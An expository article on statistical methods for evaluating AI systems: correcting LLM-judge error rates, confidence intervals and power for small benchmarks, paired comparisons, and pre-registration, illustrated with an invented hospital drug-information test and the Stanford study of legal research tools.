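Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 76% of a system's answers. The true share of correct answers is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70, or 80%. This is consistent with the observed pass rate, because if 80 of 100 answers are correct, the judge passes 72 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 76.

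Uncorrected scores also make systems look more alike. With this judge, a system that is right 40% of the time would score 48%, so the gap between it and the 80% system would shrink from 40 points to 28.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives enough detail to apply the formula to a real model judge that graded answers about statutes. The judge agreed with human raters 88% of the time and passed 62% of the answers, while the raters accepted 72%. Its sensitivity works out at 85% and its specificity at 97%. Sensitivity was lower because the judge often failed answers that were right but not specific enough.

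### Why the correction adds uncertainty

The team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that experts have also graded, and those estimates are uncertain. Dividing by 0.70 then enlarges every error. A weaker judge makes the divisor smaller and the errors larger. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 is useless because it passes right and wrong answers equally often.

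Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the total uncertainty. If the judge grades n answers, and experts have separately graded m₁ correct and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[observed(1 − observed)/n + T² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − T)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

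Suppose the invented judge grades 1,000 answers, and experts grade another 200 and find 160 correct. The raw score is 76%, plus or minus 2.6 points at the 95% confidence level. That range is narrow but excludes the true value of 80%. The corrected score is 80%, plus or minus 7.4 points.

If the team had ignored the judge and used only the experts' 200 grades, the margin would have been about 5.5 points, so the 1,000 model grades made the estimate worse in this example. Lee and colleagues' analysis of when this happens implies that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using, and about 89% if the tested system is right on 80% of the questions. They checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was good enough to beat human grading alone. On an easier benchmark, a judge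 did meet the requirement.

In their simulations, the corrected range contained the true score about 95% of the time, as it should. The uncorrected range almost never did.

### When the error rates differ between systems

The formula assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every system. The biases described above make that unlikely, because A and B may differ in length, tone and model family.

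Suppose systems A and B are both right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of right answers from each. It fails 80% of B's wrong answers but only 60% of A's, because A's sound more confident. A then scores 80% and B 76%. If the team corrects both scores using B's error rates, A rises to about 86% and B to 80%. The correction widens the gap from 4 points to about 6, even though the systems are equally accurate.

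Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an LLM judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the estimated deficit to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, so the entire interval wrongly placed Gemma behind.

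Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each system before comparing the systems. For this judge, the value was 0.38 with Qwen's answers and only 0.09 with Gemma's, a clear warning against using a shared correction. Similar values don't guarantee a good result, though. On mathematics questions, the two values were too close to tell apart, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between models that were practically equal.

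Using separate error rates for each system avoids this mistake, but it requires experts to grade answers from both. It also left the biology comparison too uncertain to be useful.

### Combining expert and model grades

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few expert grades with many model grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that it corrects the judge's average bias directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Experts grade a random sample of the answers, the judge grades all of them, and the estimate is

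experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose experts pass 83 of 100 answers drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The judge passes 79 of the same 100, but only 76% of all 1,000. The sample was therefore probably a little easier than the rest, which would make the experts' 83% too high. If λ is 1, the estimate falls by the full 3 points to 80%.

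λ controls how much the judge's grades count. The original method fixed it at 1, but a later version called PPI++ sets it from the data, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes. If the judge wrongly fails eight of the 100 sampled answers and wrongly passes four, the best value is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 81%. The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 7.4 for the experts' grades alone. A judge whose grades are unrelated to the experts' would get a λ near zero and do little damage.

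In Fiedler's biology test, this method put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead (14.9 points instead of 4.8). He found it the most reliable of the methods he compared, as long as experts grade a sample from each system.

Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity correction because it can reuse old expert grades. If this year's answers are better than last year's, their method remains unbiased as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference based on last year's sample is biased. Prediction-powered inference is better suited to a hospital comparing two new systems, because the hospital can draw a fresh sample from each.

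### evalstats

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a free Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to small evaluations. Arawjo used it to investigate the common practice of showing that an LLM judge agrees well with human raters on a small sample, and then running statistical tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them.

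For each of nine standard tests, Arawjo simulated 2,046 situations with no real difference and ran each one 200 times. The situations varied in the judge's bias and noise, the number of answers and the number of human grades. A sound test should have a false positive rate of about 5%. The corrected tests stayed close to that rate, while the same tests on raw judge scores often exceeded it.

High agreement did not prevent false findings. With ratings from 1 to 5, they were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on a version of kappa for such scales. With pass-or-fail grades, higher kappa reduced the risk, but false findings still occurred about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81. A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias toward one group becomes statistically significant.

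Arawjo also tested the package on 860 real essays by students learning English, written on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the average of six model judges agreed substantially with the raters (kappa = 0.66). But a test on the judges' raw scores found a highly significant difference (p = 0.0002), largely because the judges overrated essays on one topic. The corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When he repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples, the corrected test wrongly found a difference 5% of the time.

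The simulations can only include the biases that Arawjo thought of, and the six judges were mostly small, older models. The method also depends on good human grades for a random sample of answers. If pharmacists choose which answers to grade because they look interesting, or adjust the judge's prompt after seeing where it disagreed with them on those answers, the correction will understate the judge's errors. The team should tune the prompt only on practice questions.

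Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per system and never fewer than 15. He expresses the benefit of the judge as an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of answers that experts grade, N is the total, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's grades and theirs. He advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and giving up on the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

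If pharmacists grade 30 of each system's 120 answers and ρ² is 0.4, the effective sample is 43, so the model judge adds the equivalent of only 13 pharmacist-graded answers per system. Arawjo advises grading everything by hand when the set is small enough. The hospital should have its pharmacists grade all 240 answers and use a model judge mainly for the 1,920 claims and their citations. To check the judge's work on claims, the pharmacists should grade every claim in a random sample of whole answers, since errors tend to cluster within an answer. The sample should cover the same questions for A and B, so that a hard question counts against both.

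## What a small set of questions can show

Even if pharmacists graded every answer perfectly, a different sample of questions would have given systems A and B different scores. More questions would reduce this uncertainty, but questions with expert answers are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost around $2 million to produce. They note that specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of questions per task. A hospital with 25 questions of one kind and 75 of another therefore needs to know which conclusions so few questions can support.

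### These questions or all such questions

In the invented test, A answered 57 of the 75 questions with known answers correctly, or 76%. The chief pharmacist could read this figure as A's accuracy on those 75 questions, or as an estimate of its accuracy on all questions of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026).

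The difference affects how certain the score is. If A gave the same 75 answers every time, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 76%. Its generalized accuracy could still plausibly lie between 65% and 84%, because 75 other questions might have been easier or harder. Hospitals usually need generalized accuracy, since their staff will ask new questions. The estimate applies only to questions chosen in the same way, so careful sampling still matters.

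Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). They compared ordinary averages with generalized linear mixed models, a technique that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In a simple version, p is the probability that a system answers a question correctly, and

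log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

The analyst treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, then uses the spread among the tested questions to estimate how much the difficulty of untested ones varies.

According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different amounts of uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual formula gave ranges that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its ranges for generalized accuracy were valid, but repeated runs narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could be confident about which model did better on the test but not about which would do better on new questions.

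The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question, which an average combines. The language models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading small tables and one on spotting invalid arguments. On the tables, they were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from one question to another. A hospital would handle these patterns differently, because if A always fails the same questions, its documents may have a gap, while if it fails unpredictably, asking twice may expose the error.

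This extra information depends on extra assumptions. Arawjo points out that Keller and colleagues analysed only right-or-wrong scores and acknowledge that very small benchmarks limit what any standard method can do. With two systems and 75 questions, the hospital has too little data to gain much from a mixed model, so it can use simpler formulas.

### From a score to a range

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title), which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. If p̂ is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the interval is

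p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

System B corrected 20 of 25 false premises, so its interval is 80% plus or minus 16 points, or 64% to 96%.

This approximation is inaccurate when there are few questions or the score is close to 0% or 100%. For example, A falsely challenged one of 25 control questions, which gives an interval from −4% to 12%, although a rate can't be negative. With a perfect score, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. A system that is right 96% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all 25 questions right, and the formula would then give an interval of exactly 100%, which excludes the true value.

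Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to measure the problem. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also gave intervals that were too narrow. After running later simulations, Arawjo advised against using the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 questions.

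The Wilson interval is a better choice. With z = 1.96, it is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For B's 20 of 25, the interval is (0.877 ± 0.175) / 1.154, or 61% to 91%. For A's 10 of 25, it is (0.477 ± 0.207) / 1.154, or 23% to 59%. The extra terms move the middle of the interval towards 50% and keep its ends between 0% and 100%. A's single false challenge now gives an interval of about 1% to 20%, and B's three give 4% to 30%.

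A Bayesian interval is usually similar. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes what was plausible before the test. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, after S correct answers out of n, accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 of 25, this is again 61% to 91%. Anyone who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy is in that range, which a confidence interval does not strictly allow.

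The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval contains every true rate that an exact test would not reject. It is guaranteed to cover the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. For B, it runs from 59% to 93%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong scores. All these intervals assume the grades are correct, so a model judge's errors would add uncertainty.

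### When no serious error appears

Suppose that A gives no dangerous dose in 25 questions. If its true rate of dangerous answers is r, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − r)²⁵

If 11% of answers were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in the test would still be about 5%. A test with no dangerous answers is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a dangerous answer to one question in nine.

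The number of clean answers needed to rule out a rate of r or higher is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − r)

rounded up. Ruling out 1% takes 299 clean answers, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. A quick approximation is that n clean answers rule out rates above 3/n. A single error raises the requirement considerably. If the plan allows for one, the team needs 473 answers to rule out 1%.

These calculations apply only to independent questions drawn at random from those that staff ask. If the team asked 30 questions ten times each, it would have 300 answers but could not rule out a 1% error rate, because the test would miss dangerous errors on any other question.

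### Comparing two systems question by question

System A answered 57 of the 75 questions correctly and System B answered 54, a gap of 4 percentage points. Both systems received the same questions, so the team can compare their results on each one.

| Invented result | B right | B not right |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 45 | 12 |
| A not right | 9 | 9 |

The systems had the same result on 54 questions, so those questions don't help show which is more accurate. Of the other 21, A did better on 12 and B on 9. If the systems were equally accurate, each of these 21 questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the chance that 21 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 9 in either direction. It is about 0.66, so A's lead could easily be luck.

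This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Its p-values are slightly too high with small samples, so Arawjo recommends a version called mid-p, which counts splits of exactly 12 to 9 at half weight. That lowers the p-value to 0.52, which doesn't change the conclusion.

An interval for the gap is more informative. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference in scores on each question. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one system is right and δ is the gap, the standard error is approximately

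√((d − δ²)/n)

Here d is 0.28 and δ is 0.04, so the standard error is 6.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 8 points in B's favour to 16 in A's. If the team treated the scores as two separate samples, the interval would run from 10 points in B's favour to 18 in A's. Pairing narrows the interval because the same questions tend to be difficult for different systems, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty.

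The result doesn't show that A and B are equally accurate, since the interval includes differences that would matter to a hospital. Bowyer and colleagues suggest also calculating the probability that one system is better. Their simpler Bayesian method, which ignores the pairing, gives a probability of roughly 70% that A is more accurate.

Researchers disagree about which paired interval is best for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. In Arawjo's simulations, an older formula by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster, while the Bayesian method deteriorated above about 125 questions. The Bonett-Price formula adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of questions. It also gives an interval of −8 to +16 for A and B.

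B's lead on false premises is much stronger evidence. B corrected 20 of 25 and A corrected 10, so there were at least ten that only B corrected. The p-value depends on how many both corrected, but even in the least favourable case, where only B corrected 15 and only A corrected 5, it is 0.04. The difference in false challenges, three against one, gives a p-value of at least 0.5.

Counting wins across several benchmarks can be misleading. In a fictional example from Miller, the model Galleon leads Dreadnought by 2.5 points on one test and trails by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three tests. The test Galleon wins has 5,000 questions, while one of the others has only 164 and the third contains groups of related questions.

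### How many questions a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a real gap of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the required number of paired questions is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

To detect a true gap of 4 points between A and B, with the same rate of disagreement, the hospital would need 7.85 × 0.2784 / 0.0016, or roughly 1,370 questions. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple that number. When planning a test, the team should use the smallest gap that matters to the hospital rather than an observed gap, which may be too large or too small by chance.

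In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But the calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. It should be 1/12, because each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5. With that correction, the answer is about 727 questions.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the systems disagree, so 1,000 is not the right target for every comparison. If two versions of a product disagreed on only 5% of questions, about 240 questions would be enough to detect a 4-point gap.

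In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed. Across 40 comparisons of small open models, a calculation that ignored pairing required a median of 2.15 times as many questions. For A and B, the ratio is smaller, about 1.4, because their successes are only weakly correlated. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.

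Kotawala also warns about power calculators designed for separate samples. Users may take the number given for each group and then reduce it to account for pairing. In one example, doing this with three common formulas or tools gave 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

Even very large benchmarks can have too few questions to support a ranking. On a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine score gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power.

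A significant result can also be less secure than it looks. If a gap only just reaches p = 0.05 and equals the true gap, a second set of questions of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049 by an approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one, so whether it was significant at the 0.05 level depended on the choice of test.

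### Related questions

The formulas so far assume that each question provides independent evidence. If five questions concern the same medicine and the system has retrieved an outdated leaflet, it may get all five wrong for one reason. For groups of m questions with correlation ρ between results in the same group, the effective number of questions is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so 75 questions give about as much information as 34 independent ones. The range for A's accuracy then widens from 65–84% to roughly 60–87%.

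Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take into account whether results for questions in the same group tend to be high or low together. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as one that ignored the groups. It was almost twice as large for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were still too narrow in small tests, and that a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group performed better.

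When comparing two systems, the team needs the correlation between the differences in their scores. If both systems score badly on questions about one medicine, much of the shared difficulty cancels out. If A beats B mainly on interactions, the differences cluster there and the comparison becomes less certain. Kotawala found an extreme case on MMLU-Pro. Detecting a 6.6-point gap between two neighbouring systems seemed to require only 432 questions, but the estimate rose to 13,621 after he allowed for the benchmark's 14 subjects. The second figure is rough because it depends on so few subjects.

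The hospital can avoid much of this loss by spreading its questions over many medicines. If it needs several about one medicine, it should report the number of medicines as well as the number of questions. A false-premise question and its control are related too, so 25 pairs provide less evidence than 50 unrelated questions.

### What repeated runs can save

A system may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. If V is the variance between questions, W the average variance between runs on the same question, and K the number of runs, the variance of the average score is

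(V + W/K) / n

More runs reduce only the W term. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but even unlimited runs would reduce it by only two-thirds, making the interval about 42% narrower. The team needs more questions to narrow it further.

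Repeated runs can be especially useful for comparisons, because pairing already removes some of the data noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to about 7, once the slip in the variance is corrected. The size of the reduction depends on how much each system's answers vary between runs. If A and B each repeated their own answers exactly, the hospital would learn nothing from more runs.

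The team must average the runs for each question before calculating the interval. Four runs of 25 questions give 100 answers, but treating them as answers to 100 different questions would make the result look more certain than it is.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer, instead of repeating runs. In his true-or-false example, the lowest temperature makes each answer always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance for a single run at the normal setting, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The team would also be testing a setting that pharmacists won't use.

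### Many comparisons

If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the differences is real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The hospital could reach 20 tests by comparing A and B on five scores for each of the four kinds of question. Tests that use the same answers are not independent, so the exact chance would differ, but it would still be above 5%.

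The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, only p-values up to 0.0025 count as significant. B's lead on false premises would count as significant only if A had corrected no premise that B missed, which would give a split of 10 to 0 and a p-value of 0.002. With the correction, the hospital would also need about 2,600 questions instead of 1,370 to detect a 4-point gap in accuracy.

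Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so it is better suited to a broad search for differences that the team will check again. Arawjo recommends methods that use the correlation between tests, such as Romano-Wolf, but only with at least 30 questions.

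Limiting the number of primary tests also helps. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to its primary tests and reported the others separately as exploratory, with uncorrected p-values. The hospital could do the same if it chose its main comparison in advance.

Checking the results repeatedly during a test causes a similar problem. If the team looked after every ten questions and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05, each look would add another chance of a false alarm. Special methods allow continuous monitoring, but on MMLU-Pro they roughly doubled the number of questions Kotawala needed.

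### Choosing informative questions and modelling difficulty

Researchers have tried to reduce the cost of large benchmarks by selecting a small subset of questions that predicts the full score. Random selection is hard to beat on average because, as *HoloCosm* (2026) explains, it estimates the full benchmark's average without needing results from other models. However, evaluators usually choose one subset and keep using it, and that subset may represent the full benchmark poorly. *HoloCosm* drew ten random subsets at each of several sizes from three benchmarks and found that some were much more representative than others. It instead uses earlier models' answers to select the questions.

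More elaborate ways of selecting questions don't always help. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) cites research in which an extension of random sampling estimated scores about as well as other methods when each selected 50 questions. It also cites evidence that some selection methods made results more variable.

A subset can save the cost of running and grading the full benchmark, but it can't make the benchmark more representative. If a score on 1,000 questions estimates performance on new questions with an uncertainty of 2.5 points, a score on even a perfectly chosen 50 of them would be at least as uncertain. The hospital has no larger benchmark to shorten, so these methods would save it little.

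Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, accounts for the difficulty of each question. Its simplest model has the same form as the mixed-model equation above. According to *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), an average score on part of a benchmark is often unreliable because it depends on the difficulty of the selected questions. Item response models can correct for this, which lets evaluators compare systems that answered different questions.

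They also make adaptive testing possible, in which each question depends on the previous answers. In the simplest model, a question provides p(1 − p) units of information about the system's ability, where p is the system's chance of answering correctly. That is 0.25 for a question with a 50% chance and about 0.05 for one with a 95% chance, so the first provides roughly five times as much information.

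But somebody first has to estimate how difficult each question is, which normally takes answers from many systems. The 2025 paper tries to avoid collecting those answers by training a model to predict difficulty from a question's content. A hospital couldn't simply ask pharmacists to rate the questions, because in NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

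Data from public benchmarks can also be incomplete in misleading ways. Stanford AIMS Lab describes results from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, that cover only 88.8% of the possible pairings of 72 models with 1,055 problems. Older models had answered only the earlier problems, so the gaps are not random. A model's estimated ability may also partly reflect the software around it. This matters less for a hospital buying a complete product, but results for the underlying model may not apply to that product.

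An ability estimate can't replace evidence about rare errors. A system may do well on difficult questions and still recommend a dangerous dose for one neglected group of patients. If the team used adaptive testing to ask fewer questions, systems A and B might also receive different ones, and the team couldn't compare them directly on every question.

### What 25, 100, 300 and 1,000 questions can support

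The table assumes independent questions and one run of each. The last column also assumes that the two systems disagree on 28% of questions, as A and B do.

| Questions | Range for a score of 80% | Highest serious-error rate compatible with no errors | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61–91% | 11% | About 26 points |
| 100 | 71–87% | 3% | About 14 points |
| 300 | 75–84% | 1% | About 8 points |
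| 1,000 | 77–82% | 0.3% | About 5 points |

With 25 questions, a team can find a glaring weakness, such as A's failure to correct most false premises. It can't establish that a serious error is rare, or distinguish a false-challenge rate of 4% from one of 12%. The table's figure of 26 points is also optimistic, because the systems would disagree on only about seven questions, and one system would have to do better on all seven for the exact test to give a p-value below 0.05.

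A hundred questions are enough to estimate accuracy roughly and detect large differences between systems, but not to choose between two good products a few points apart. If the choice depends on such a small gap, the hospital should treat the choice as unresolved.

Finding no serious errors in answers to 300 questions can rule out a serious-error rate of 1%. A single serious error would leave that claim unsupported, and even a few related questions would weaken it. If the questions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 300 questions would estimate accuracy only about as well as 136 independent ones.

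A thousand questions can detect a gap of about 5 points, but still not the 4-point gap between A and B. Adding more questions also can't make up for unsuitable ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that construct validity comes before statistical precision.

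## Pre-registering the evaluation

The intervals and tests described so far are valid only if the team would have done the same analysis however the answers had turned out. If it chooses its analysis after seeing the scores, its margin of error is too narrow, and nobody can work out by how much. Pre-registration guards against this by having the team publish a dated record of its questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before it sees any results. Readers can later compare the plan with the report.

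### Choices that can bend a result

In the invented test, A answered 57 of the 75 questions with known answers correctly and B answered 54. A alone was right on 12 questions, and B alone on nine. Suppose a pharmacist who prefers B rereads the 12 and decides that four are ambiguous. Without them, B leads by 54 to 53. A colleague who prefers A could find four ambiguous questions among the nine that only B got right, and A would then lead by 57 to 50. Both may be sincere, because almost any question looks ambiguous to someone who wants to drop it.

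Changing the definition of an error can also reverse the ranking. A gave 18 wrong answers and B gave 6, so B looks three times as safe. But if the team counts any answer that doesn't help the pharmacist as an error, B's 15 abstentions bring its total to 21, and A ranks higher.

The team could also change the prompt or the grader. After noticing that A never abstained, it could tell A that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply, run the questions again and report only the second run. The new prompt may well be better, but the comparison is unfair unless B gets it too. Switching to a model judge that scores cautious answers higher would similarly help B.

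Finally, somebody has to choose the headline result. A leads on accuracy and citation support and makes fewer false challenges, while B leads on false premises, unsettled questions and calibration. Either vendor could write a press release that favors its own system using only accurate figures.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how widely social media posts spread. A model could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but it explained only about 35% of the variation when the task was to predict the number of reposts. Few posts reach ten reposts, so predicting "no" every time would almost always be right. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first and report nearly perfect accuracy.

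### What a registration fixes

Online registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted timestamp each plan. The author can publish the plan immediately or keep it private until the results are ready.

A hospital that wants to keep its questions secret can register a cryptographic hash of them, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the questions from the string. If the hospital later shows the file to an independent pharmacist, she can compute the hash again and confirm that the questions are the ones it registered. The hash proves nothing until somebody does this check, so the hospital must keep the exact file. Even saving it in another format would change the hash.

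Here is a short registration for the invented test, as the team might have written it before collecting any answers.

| Item | Invented registration |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A and B correct different shares of false premises |
| Questions | 120 questions in groups of 50, 25, 25 and 20, with a hash of the file that contains them and their reference answers |
| Systems | The named versions of A and B at their default settings, both tested in the same week |
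| Prompt | The pharmacist's message and nothing else, in a new conversation each time |
| Scoring guide | Version 1.0, with its hash. A reply with grade 2 or 3 corrects the premise |
| Graders | Two pharmacists who don't know which system wrote the answer, and a third to settle differences |
| Exclusions | Only questions whose reference answer proves wrong, in the view of pharmacists who have not seen the systems' answers. The team drops them for both systems and reports the results with and without them |
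| Main analysis | McNemar's test (mid-p version) on the 25 false-premise questions, at the 5% level |
| Other analyses | Every other score, with its 95% interval and no claim of significance |
| Sample size and stopping | One answer per question. Nobody calculates a score until the pharmacists have graded all 240 answers |
| Technical failures | Two more attempts, after which the question counts as unanswered |

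The wording must be precise enough for a stranger to apply. A rule to "exclude unclear questions" would not constrain the team at all. The rule in the table allows exclusion for only one reason and bars anyone who has seen the answers from making the decision.

Naming one main analysis in advance also affects what the hospital can conclude. If the team adjusted for 20 tests, B's lead on false premises would be significant only if A had corrected no premise that B missed. If that comparison is the single registered test, the lead is significant regardless of how many premises both systems corrected, with a mid-p value between 0.001 and about 0.03. The team can't get the same benefit by picking out that test afterwards.

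### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe their study, *Hallucination-Free?*, as the first pre-registered evaluation of AI tools for legal research. Legal publishers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid false answers, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. The researchers tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, and compared them with GPT-4 without access to any documents. The results are out of date because they cover the systems of spring 2024, but the study is still a good test of what pre-registration can do.

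The researchers used 202 questions in four groups. They took 40 word for word from a legal benchmark and a set of bar exam practice questions, and wrote or adapted the other 162.

| Group | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Bar exam questions, legal doctrines, what a court decided |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Points on which federal courts disagree, recent changes in the law |
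| False premise | 22 | For example, a request for a case that makes it theft to absorb sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote an opinion, when a court decided a case, how to cite it |

The researchers registered the study and its questions on OSF on March 22, 2024. Over the following month, they pasted each question into a new conversation in both Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, and also sent it to GPT-4. They tested the Westlaw tool between May 23 and 27.

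Graders first coded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, even if it had no bearing on the question. If an answer was correct, the graders then coded its citation support, recording whether it cited a suitable source, cited one that did not support it, or cited nothing. The two codes together gave one of three results:

- An accurate answer was correct and had a source that supported it.
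- An incomplete answer was either a refusal or correct but without a citation.
- A hallucinated answer was either false or correct with a citation that did not support it.

The graders did not code the citations in incorrect answers, so the study can't show how often a tool's citations were sound overall. The hospital's test avoids this gap by checking the citations for every claim.

Three people did the first grading. A fourth, who had only the written guide and could not see their grades, regraded a random 48 answers and gave 41 of them the same result (kappa 0.77). That is substantial agreement, though with 48 answers the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 73% to 93%.

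The table gives the results for all 202 questions. The last column leaves out incomplete answers and shows what share of the rest were hallucinated.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
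| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI ranked first or tied for first on every measure except incomplete answers, but the order of the other tools depends on the measure. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI, mainly because it answered so little. Westlaw's tool hallucinated less often than GPT-4 but also gave fewer accurate answers.

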